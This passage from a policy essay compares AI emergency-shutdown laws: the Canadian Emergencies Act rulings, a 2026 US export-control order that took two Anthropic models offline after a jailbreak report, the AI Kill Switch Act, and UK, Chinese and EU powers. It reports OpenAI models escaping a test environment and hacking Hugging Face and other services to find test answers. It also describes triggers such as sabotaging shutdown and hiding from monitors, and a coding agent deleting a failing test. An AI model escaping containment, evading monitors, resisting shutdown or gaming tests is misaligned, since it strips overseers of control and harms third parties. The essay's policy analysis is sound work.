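On January 16, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling (*Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*, 2026). The judges agreed that ministers deserve wide discretion in deciding whether to use the act, but only once its conditions are met. To count as a threat to Canada's security, a situation had to involve a threat of "serious violence". That meant at least bodily harm to people, or violence against property, which could include wrecking a power supply that heats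 homes but not the economic losses from a blocked bridge.

The evidence of such violence was thin. Police had found 14 firearms near the blockade at Coutts, Alberta, and charged four people with conspiracy to murder, but they had largely resolved that blockade before the declaration. CSIS had never assessed the protests as a threat to Canada's security under the law that governs the agency, although its director ultimately supported using the act. The country's top civil servant asked for another assessment on February 14, and the government declared the emergency without waiting for it. In a memo to Trudeau, the same official recommended using the act but warned that the memo's reading of the law "may be vulnerable to challenge".

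The judges also found that the police in Ottawa had enough legal authority but too few officers. Ontario could have sent more police, and the head of the federal police had written that her force had not exhausted its existing tools. Most provinces had told the cabinet that they didn't need the act, and the cabinet never explained why it disagreed. The court also held that two of the measures violated rights. One made it a crime to join certain protests, even peacefully, and the other made banks hand over customers' financial information without a warrant.

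The government appealed again, arguing that the courts had judged with hindsight and that their approach "neuters the Act", according to paNOW's *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on October 22, 2026, to hear the case, but the ruling against the government stands for now. Written arguments are due through May 2027 and there is no hearing date yet, according to the court's docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026).

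### Why they disagreed

The inquiry and the courts mostly agreed on what had happened, but they had different jobs. Rouleau had to examine the circumstances of the declaration and suggest improvements, while the courts had to decide whether it was lawful. Before the report came out, the lawyer Adam Goldenberg had argued that it wasn't Rouleau's job to rule on the legal threshold. Rouleau acknowledged that his findings did not bind the courts.

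Rouleau and the appeal judges also read the law differently. Rouleau thought the words "threat" and "serious" left room for judgment, but the judges said Parliament had narrowed them by borrowing the definition from the CSIS law. Rouleau also drew inferences from everything ministers knew, while the judges looked for evidence and reasons that the cabinet had set out at the time. The government's lawyers later explained why soldiers or ordinary criminal law would not have worked, but the judges refused to count explanations that the cabinet had never given.

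The appeal court has the better argument about this statute, because Parliament deliberately chose strict wording after the abuses of the older law, though that doesn't make the wording wise. Mosley sympathized with people who think a definition written to limit spies is a poor trigger for emergency powers, but said that only Parliament could change it. Drafters of an AI law should borrow definitions carefully, because courts may apply the old meaning to a very different problem. If drafters want economic damage to count, they should write that into the trigger.

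Rouleau's inquiry also helped the challengers, although he disagreed with them. The civil servant's memo, the police commissioner's email and the CSIS director's evidence came out through his hearings, and the challengers then used them in court. Without the inquiry, the judges would have known much less about the information ministers had.

### Ways to renew consent

Legislatures have several tools for keeping or regaining consent, and each leaves a different gap.

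| Tool | What officials must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Win a new vote on the law by a set date | The law may lapse because of an unrelated dispute |
| Reports while idle | Tell the legislature whether the power is still needed and usable | Few people read reports about a power nobody uses |
| Automatic inquiry | Explain each use in public | It comes afterwards, and its findings may not bind anyone |
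| Compensation | Pay those the government wrongly harmed | Taxpayers bear the cost, and officials may hesitate in a real emergency |
| Prompt court review | Show a judge that the trigger was met | Judges must decide quickly on technical evidence |

Only sunset clauses and reports issued while the power is idle can renew consent before anyone uses it. They work better together, since a report gives legislators something to debate when the law comes up for renewal. The report could identify who would declare the emergency, give the results of the last drill and list the firms the law now covers. Setting the expiry date well away from budget deadlines would make an accidental lapse less likely. The legislature should also vote on the power separately, not as one section of a large funding bill.

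An inquiry should be automatic because a government that has misused a power is the least likely to order an inquiry into its use. Canada's act also set a deadline, so Rouleau reported within a year of the emergency's end. An inquiry into an AI shutdown would need the developer's test results and internal messages as well as the government's documents, so the statute should give it access to both.

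Compensation is fairest when the legislature fixes the terms in advance, because the victims may later be unpopular. In 1988 Congress awarded $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American whom the government had interned during the Second World War. Ackerman calculates that, after allowing for interest, this came to $3.36 for each day of a two-year confinement. Canada's act requires the government to compensate people injured by its emergency measures. An AI law would have to specify which losses qualify. In the invented country, the cloud company that never hosted the rogue agent has a good claim for its frozen servers, much stronger than that of the developer whose agent jammed the hospitals.

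Court review gives the strongest protection, but it is often slow. Canada's emergency lasted nine days, and the first ruling on whether it was lawful took almost two years. American importers paid emergency tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court struck them down in 2026. A firm under a shutdown order could lose most of its customers while it waited for a ruling.

A statute could divide the review into two stages. Within a few days, a judge would check whether officials had some credible evidence for each part of the trigger, but would not review their choice of response. While the facts were still unclear, the executive would therefore get most of the deference that Posner and Vermeule want. Within two or three months, the court would examine the full record and could cancel the order or award compensation. A minister who expected the first hearing would have good reason to get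 the experts' assessment in writing before signing the order.

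## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two advanced AI models offline, although Congress had never created a standby power for AI. The Commerce Department used export-control law instead, so it didn't have to declare an emergency or convince a judge beforehand.

### Ten days from voluntary testing to a shutdown

President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), had given three departments 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. Under it, developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to outside partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had cyber abilities advanced enough to qualify. The order stated that its section on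 testing did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Trump had dropped a plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies in their competition with China.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, before the framework existed. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

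Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, but also competes with it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amodei then had several tense calls with Bessent and other senior officials.

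At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick imposed the restriction "until further notice", threatened civil and criminal penalties, and did not explain why it was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

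The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public release | Release to selected security partners |
| June 12 | Off for all users | Off for all users |
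| June 26 | Still off | Back for a list of US companies and agencies |
| June 30 | License requirement ends; users regain access on July 1 | License requirement ends; talks on wider access continue |

Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because it went only to organizations the government could name. Lutnick's June 26 letter exempted the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of institutions at more than 100. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

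On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments that Anthropic had made: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that the department could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to important new models and to provide computing power for government research.

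The government kept some influence after the order ended. Anthropic no longer needed a license for Mythos 5, but it said it was still coordinating with officials on which other partners, at home and abroad, could use it.

### What each side said about the danger

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest account of the government's case. On June 13 he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks considered a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious. He also denied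 any link to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a senior White House official told Politico the controls came only "after begging them for hours to work with us".

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. When the company later repeated the work with other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic also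 argued that probably no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models over them would halt new releases across the industry.

The two sides disagreed about whether officials had tried persuasion. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. According to the think tank CEPA, Anthropic says it received an ultimatum and no technical details. Officials may also have had another motive, since Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about the jailbreak.

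On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about the reported flaw, and two outside experts largely agreed with it. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and judged that the prompts supported defensive work. Anthropic had asked for her assessment, so she wasn't a disinterested reader. If weaker models could already do the same things, switching off Fable 5 prevented little harm from this flaw.

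Sacks's stronger point was about what the model could do without its safeguards. A narrow bypass is some evidence that a wider one is possible, and Anthropic expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually. Officials who had only a day to decide could reasonably have wanted a short pause while testers looked for a wider bypass. That would justify a suspension of a few days much better than an indefinite one.

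Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the decision followed from the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the department's AI testing center does such evaluations. Yet Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

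### A license requirement that starts with a letter

Export controls normally work through published rules that apply to every company and specify which goods, software and technology need a license. Writing a new rule can take months and may involve public comment. Kessler's bureau can avoid this process by sending an "is informed" letter to privately notify one company that certain transactions now need a license. The requirement takes effect at once. Kessler said in testimony reported by S&P Global (2026) that the departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary license applications but don't have to approve these letters. The bureau had earlier used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China.

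Such a letter works much like a declaration under a standby power, with an official's finding of risk as the trigger. But the law doesn't require an emergency, and the company may be the only party to see the letter.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republicans and two Democrats asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the same section.

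The other ground was a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities are a factual basis for that concern. But Lutnick's letter also covered Canadians, Britons and all other foreign nationals, and the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

It is also disputed whether using a model remotely is an export. When a programmer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, Anthropic's servers send back an answer, but the model's weights never leave the servers. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing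 law didn't cover it.

For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt releases the model. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, although engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

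The government could plausibly reply that access to a model may give away some of its technology, because foreign labs can train their own models on its answers, a process called distillation. It could also argue that certain answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build hacking tools, as Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. This second argument supports a ban on particular outputs better than a ban on all use, and Lutnick's letter named whole models. The department's case is strongest for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, but barring them could have kept the company from using some of the people it needed to fix the flaw.

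No court has settled the question, so the government still has the power it claimed in June. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It argued that the directive exceeded every statute the government might invoke, and it cited the major questions doctrine. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court.

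### Costs to customers, defenders and allies

Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). A company seeking an urgent court order has a strong incentive to describe its losses this way, and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. Its complaint that it lost its main development tool without warning is more credible. Fable 5's users also had no date for the model's return, whereas a failed bank's customers usually wait only a weekend for access to their money.

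Security researchers worried more about the people who defend computer systems. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organized by Stamos, asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Defenders have to find a vulnerability before they can repair it, so a model that refuses to look for flaws is less useful to them. Moussouris predicted that any fix would have this effect, and she was at least partly right. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

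Allied governments were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) warned that customers would turn to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the shutdown. That is weak evidence of lost customers, since share prices can rise for many reasons. But foreign hospitals and banks now have good reason to keep a second AI supplier.

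### Was existing law enough?

The government issued a binding order about a day after Amazon's warning. Supporters of the existing law can argue that an emergency power is meant to work this quickly, and that Congress need not write another. Both models were offline within hours, and the first users had Mythos 5 back two weeks later. Anthropic improved its filter and agreed to more government testing. A Commerce Department spokesman, Benno Kass, praised how much officials had done "in just two weeks", and HSF Kramer suggested that negotiating may get companies better results than suing.

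The order also gave companies more reason to follow the voluntary framework. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools" it can use if they don't. On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

Lutnick's letter also did not legally contradict the June 2 order, although it changed the administration's policy within ten days. The R Street Institute calls the letter the preclearance regime that Trump had disclaimed, but the disclaimer applies only to the order's own section on testing, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law.

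Still, officials acted quickly partly by skipping what a good emergency law would require. They had published no standard for when a model is too dangerous. Other companies had models with overlapping abilities, but there is no public sign that they received similar letters. This makes it hard for either side to prove whether officials singled out Anthropic unfairly. Hegseth, who had threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act against the company, publicly celebrated the order. In July, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reported that Kessler expected the government to establish public, industry-wide rules. The senators were still asking for the criteria three weeks later.

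The order had no time limit either. A 30-day limit would not have shortened the 18-day shutdown, but it would have changed the negotiations, because Anthropic had to bargain knowing that its models could stay off indefinitely, while the government could wait. Some of Anthropic's commitments, such as cooperation on all future models, go well beyond fixing the reported flaw.

As Rasser complains, officials also had no option between asking Anthropic to act and requiring a license for every foreign user. A law with milder steps might have let them demand Amazon's and Anthropic's test records first, or restrict only Fable 5's cybersecurity functions for a week. The list of approved Mythos 5 users was a middle step, but officials worked it out only during the shutdown.

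Export law restricts access only by foreigners, so Anthropic could legally have kept both models running for American citizens and permanent residents if it had been able to identify them. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on nationality. A developer with a working nationality check could obey a similar letter and still leave a dangerous model available to most people in the United States. Blocking foreigners might be enough if the danger is a foreign spy, but it would not stop an American criminal or a model that had escaped its developer's control. A license requirement also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

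## AI bills written as standby powers

Critics of the June order now cite it as a reason to pass a proper emergency law. Congressman Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote that the government "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument", with no risk thresholds or milder options. On July 23, 2026, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems.

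The sponsors announced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But the draft that Lieu posted is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face reported any intrusion, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The drafters therefore didn't have the breach in mind, which affects how well the bill fits it.

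### Who the American bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to an AI system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market cloud prices, the company offers the system to others (for example, through a website), and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' income. Systems offered only for personal, academic or noncommercial use would be exempt.

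The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the company earned nothing from it in 2025. On a literal reading, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest, even though officials know least about a model in its first months. A court might instead count what a company earned from all its large models, which would cover the biggest developers immediately.

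The department could settle the question itself, because the bill tells it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that. Regular updates make sense for a technology that changes this fast. They also let the department decide which companies can receive its shutdown orders.

### The duty to have a switch

The bill includes a standing duty. Within 90 days of passage, the department must write a rule requiring companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The department must also consider adding milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving a service that depends on it to an older version.

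Ninety days is a very short time to write the binding rule. The department would act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which is also responsible for the cyber-incident reporting law whose definitions were still unsettled after four years. The timetable is also odd because the agency has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so they are due three months after the binding rule.

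The bill also exempts a company from penalties for any technical defect it corrects within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a faulty log file, but a company that discovered during an emergency that its switch didn't work could apparently avoid a penalty by repairing it weeks later. The bill does not require regular tests, which would find most such faults earlier.

### Four kinds of incident

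The department can issue an order only after a "covered incident", which must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
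- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Only the death and damage test requires harm to have already occurred. The other three tests would let officials act on a warning sign, so the bill partly avoids the usual drawback of triggers based on a measured event, which is that they activate too late to prevent harm.

The loss-of-control test, however, is very loose. The bill gives examples, such as a system that gains access to its own weights without permission or changes its own safety restrictions, but does not limit the test to them. A coding agent that is asked to fix a bug and instead deletes the failing test has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. Failures this small are common, so an official who wanted to act against a particular company could probably find an incident that meets the test in most weeks.

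### From order to appeal

The homeland security secretary may order a company to act after deciding that an incident has occurred there, without separately declaring an emergency. Regulators make a similar finding about a single failing bank. The secretary must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither can block the order.

The bill requires action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance, with a visit if necessary. It must also report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

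The secretary can issue orders only after an incident has "occurred". Some supporters describe a broader power. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in the sponsors' announcement that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", according to Congressman Ted Lieu. The bill mentions credible risk only in the list of factors the department must consider when writing the rule on shutdown capability.

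Under the bill, companies have 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it, so a developer could comply and still tell the government about a runaway system two weeks after the damage. Officials might hear sooner from a victim or a researcher, and they could issue a subpoena.

A company that objects to an order faces three deadlines.

| Deadline | What it means |
|---|---|
| 48 hours after the order | The company's last chance to ask the secretary to reconsider; the order stays in force meanwhile |
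| 5 days after that request | The secretary must answer, and silence counts as a refusal |
| 60 days after the order | The company's last chance to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., for review |

The bill doesn't make the company wait for the secretary's answer before going to court, so it could file on the first day and ask the judges to suspend the order. But the judges have no deadline like the 24 hours allowed for a contested takeover of a giant financial company, so a model could stay off for months while the court considered the case. The bill gives the right of review only to the company under the order, so a customer like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June shutdown, would have to rely on another law.

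The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the standing rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. A company that only just qualified, with $500 million in yearly revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be more than 14 times its daily revenue. For a company taking in $100 million a day, it would be a fifth, and executives who thought the order was mistaken might pay the fine for a while rather than comply. The attorney general could then ask a court to enforce the order.

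### What the bill leaves out

Under the bill, a shutdown order would have no end date. The secretary would not have to renew it or explain after a month why it was still necessary, and the company would have to persuade the secretary or a court to lift it. The June order could therefore have been as open-ended under the bill as it was under export law.

The bill has no sunset clause and provides no money for the work it gives CISA. Congress could fund the work in a separate law, but idle powers have often failed to get funding. The bill also exempts from public-records laws the nonpublic information that companies submit. This would keep trade secrets and security flaws confidential, but it would also make it hard for outsiders to judge how often incidents occur or whether officials treat companies alike.

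In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress meets in January, when it would otherwise expire. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18 and will control the House from January, so he should be in a good position to reintroduce the bill, which would give him a chance to correct the text.

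### OpenAI's escaped models

Lieu and Moran said their bill "addresses the problems caused by" both the OpenAI breach and the models behind the June order, but as written it probably would not have applied to either.

OpenAI's models got out of a restricted environment and reached the open internet while the company was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. They broke into Hugging Face's working systems to look for answers to the test. They were loose for four days, used exposed logins to enter at least four other online services, and targeted a customer of another AI company, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

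The bill might not cover this event, even though it looks like the kind a kill switch is for. The bill excludes whatever happens in structured testing, and OpenAI said that the event "occurred during an internal evaluation". The government could reply that the exclusion ended when the models escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". That is a good argument about red-teaming, but the phrase "other structured testing" has no such limit, and OpenAI could say that the models were still trying to complete the test when they attacked Hugging Face.

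OpenAI could also object that, as Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. Developers use their newest models internally before they sell them, so the bill leaves out some of the most capable systems when their behavior is least familiar.

The gaps affect several companies. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also hacked other companies during security tests, and LawAI lists the UK's AI Security Institute among the organizations that announced serious containment failures last summer. The exemption sensibly spares developers from reporting every alarming thing a model does inside a sealed test environment. It would still do so if it covered only conduct that stayed inside that environment.

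Even a well-drafted order might have come too late. OpenAI was running the models itself and could presumably have stopped them within minutes of noticing what they were doing. Better monitoring would have helped more than giving someone else the authority to switch them off. The government's authority matters more when a company knows about a problem and refuses to act, or when several companies have to act together.

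### The June order under the bill

The June order followed a report that Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 could get around some of its safeguards. On the public evidence, nobody had died, and the model had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from its monitors. The secretary might have argued that a model that helps with a forbidden request is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, but by that reasoning every successful jailbreak would be a loss of control.

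The bill would probably have given officials no authority in June. Whether that is a defect depends on how serious the flaw in Fable 5 was. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work, the government should not have been able to shut the model down. But if testers had found a way to unlock all of its hacking abilities, officials would have had to wait for an attack that qualified as a covered incident before they could act. A better law would let officials restrict a model for a few days on credible evidence of a severe flaw, and require proof of more serious danger for a longer restriction.

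The bill also leaves existing powers alone, so the Commerce Department could still send another export-control letter. An official who couldn't show a covered incident could use the older law, which doesn't require one. Congress could prevent this by making the new power the only way to order a shutdown for safety reasons and reserving export controls for cases about foreign access.

### Britain's last-resort powers

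In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power as an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, worked with him on it, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The amendment's backers include Labour and Conservative members, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, and an independent.

The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers or the AI systems running in them. The powers would not exist until ministers made those regulations, and a government that disliked the idea could choose never to make them.

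A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that someone or something has compromised an important computer system, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk. The risk can be large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. This test is narrower than the American bill's loss-of-control scenario, but it does not require the catastrophe to have happened. It covers criminals who use AI as well as AI systems acting on their own.

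Sobel told the Commons on June 2 that the power would cover "the development of superintelligent AI" in British data centers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). His text does not seem to cover it. The AI system must already be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services, and it must have contributed to a compromise. A dangerous model that a company was training in secret would meet neither condition. The text mentions superintelligence only in a list of subjects for reports to Parliament.

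The amendment would do much more than the American bill to keep the power ready for use. Data centers would have to install the necessary equipment, maintain a secure line to the minister and take part in regular emergency exercises. Every six months, ministers would report on possible causes of an AI emergency. After using the power, they would have to give Parliament their reasons within seven days and seek a debate in each House. A data center could reopen only after an incident report and steps to prevent a repeat.

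The amendment does not limit how long a shutdown can last. If officials step in to enforce the rules, for example by closing a building, an operator can ask the High Court to cancel the measure or award compensation. The text provides no similar appeal against the original shutdown order, so an operator would have to rely on the courts' general power to review ministers' decisions.

Sobel's proposal has not succeeded so far. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons considered it with other new clauses on June 16. In September a Liberal Democrat peer, Tim Clement-Jones, proposed similar powers, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, which suggests that the Commons had not added Sobel's. The government rejected calls for a kill switch that month, according to Hale's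 *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

Hale's title raises the serious objection that a British switch would not stop a superintelligence built in the United States. A minister in London can close a data center in Leeds but not one in Texas. The power could still protect British hospitals from an attack launched through British servers.

The same bill also lets ministers give directions for national security purposes, and the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets them make temporary emergency regulations when serious harm threatens. Those regulations expire after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. No government used them, even for Covid-19. The regulations might let ministers close a data center, but they don't require anyone to install equipment or rehearse, which are the parts of Sobel's amendment that would be hardest to improvise.

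The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had argued in late 2025 for related powers that would let ministers compel AI companies to share information in an emergency and to restrict public access to a model. The power to demand information would probably be more useful at first, because officials can't sensibly order anything else until they know which model is responsible.

### Acting on a warning

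The powers in both bills take effect after an incident or a compromise. Rasser's proposed 72-hour review would start earlier, after a credible report of an acute threat. Any temporary order that followed would lapse unless the new agency justified it in writing within 30 days.

This plan fits the June episode better than Lieu's bill does. Officials could have opened a review when they received Amazon's findings, compared Fable 5 with other models, and restricted only its cybersecurity functions in the meantime. The 30-day limit would also have given Anthropic a fixed date to use in negotiations. The plan would have helped less with OpenAI's escaped models, which could do a lot of damage in 72 hours. For an escape already under way, an agency would need authority to act before completing its review.

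China has gone further toward treating AI as an ordinary subject of emergency planning. It is extending its national emergency framework, which covers prevention, warning, response and recovery, to AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2025 paper that reviewed China's rules for generative AI, found that the prevention and warning phases for AI were still under development. For these phases, it proposed that developers test models for dangerous abilities before release and decide in advance what to do if the results cross a set threshold, as some already do.

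Chinese emergency law also grades warnings by color, from blue up to red. At the lower levels, officials mostly collect information and watch more closely. At the higher levels, they can put rescue teams on standby and close places at risk. An AI law with similar levels might let officials demand test results at the lowest level and order a shutdown only at the highest. Officials could then act while they were still unsure, an option the World Health Organization's committee lacked in January 2020.

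The framework's checks on officials are weak, so that part would be harder for democracies to copy. In China, the government that declares an emergency largely decides when it ends, and companies have little chance of defeating it in court. Democracies could adopt the graded warnings and add the deadlines and judicial review that China's system lacks.

### European powers that need no emergency

The European Union's AI Act instead places standing duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also had enforcement powers that it can use without declaring an emergency. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to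 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An authority of this kind has advantages. Its staff use their milder powers in ordinary years, so they learn how the companies work. Nobody has to argue about whether an emergency exists, and officials are not tempted to define "emergency" too broadly.

The European deadlines for reporting incidents are also much shorter than the American bill's. A code of practice that many leading developers have signed calls for a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

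But these powers may be slow in a crisis. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, although officials can skip this step when the matter is urgent. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI could argue that its July test falls outside European law as well.

A permanent power to recall products requires a permanent regulator, which costs money and draws political opposition. In the United States, the president's June 2 order disclaimed even a licensing system. That makes a standby emergency power easier to pass there than a European-style regulator, even if the regulator would do the job better.

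| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Measures | Duration | Review | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident | Homeland security secretary | Any proportionate step up to shutdown | No limit | Secretary, then appeals court | Duty to have a switch; no funds or drills |
| Sobel's amendment | AI-related compromise with catastrophic risk | UK minister | Shutdown of AI systems or data centers | No limit | Report and debate in Parliament; partial right to go to the High Court | Equipment, drills, six-monthly reports |
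| Rasser's plan | Credible report of an acute threat | New expert agency | Temporary order | Lapses without written reasons in 30 days | Written reasons | Regular testing of models |
| China's framework | Warning or event, graded by severity | Local or national government | Monitoring, rising to closures | Until officials judge the danger controlled | Mainly inside government | Plans and drills |
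| EU AI Act | Serious risk or broken rules; no emergency | European Commission | Documents, fixes, restriction, recall | No fixed limit | EU courts | Permanent staff and standing duties |

### Loose triggers and political abuse

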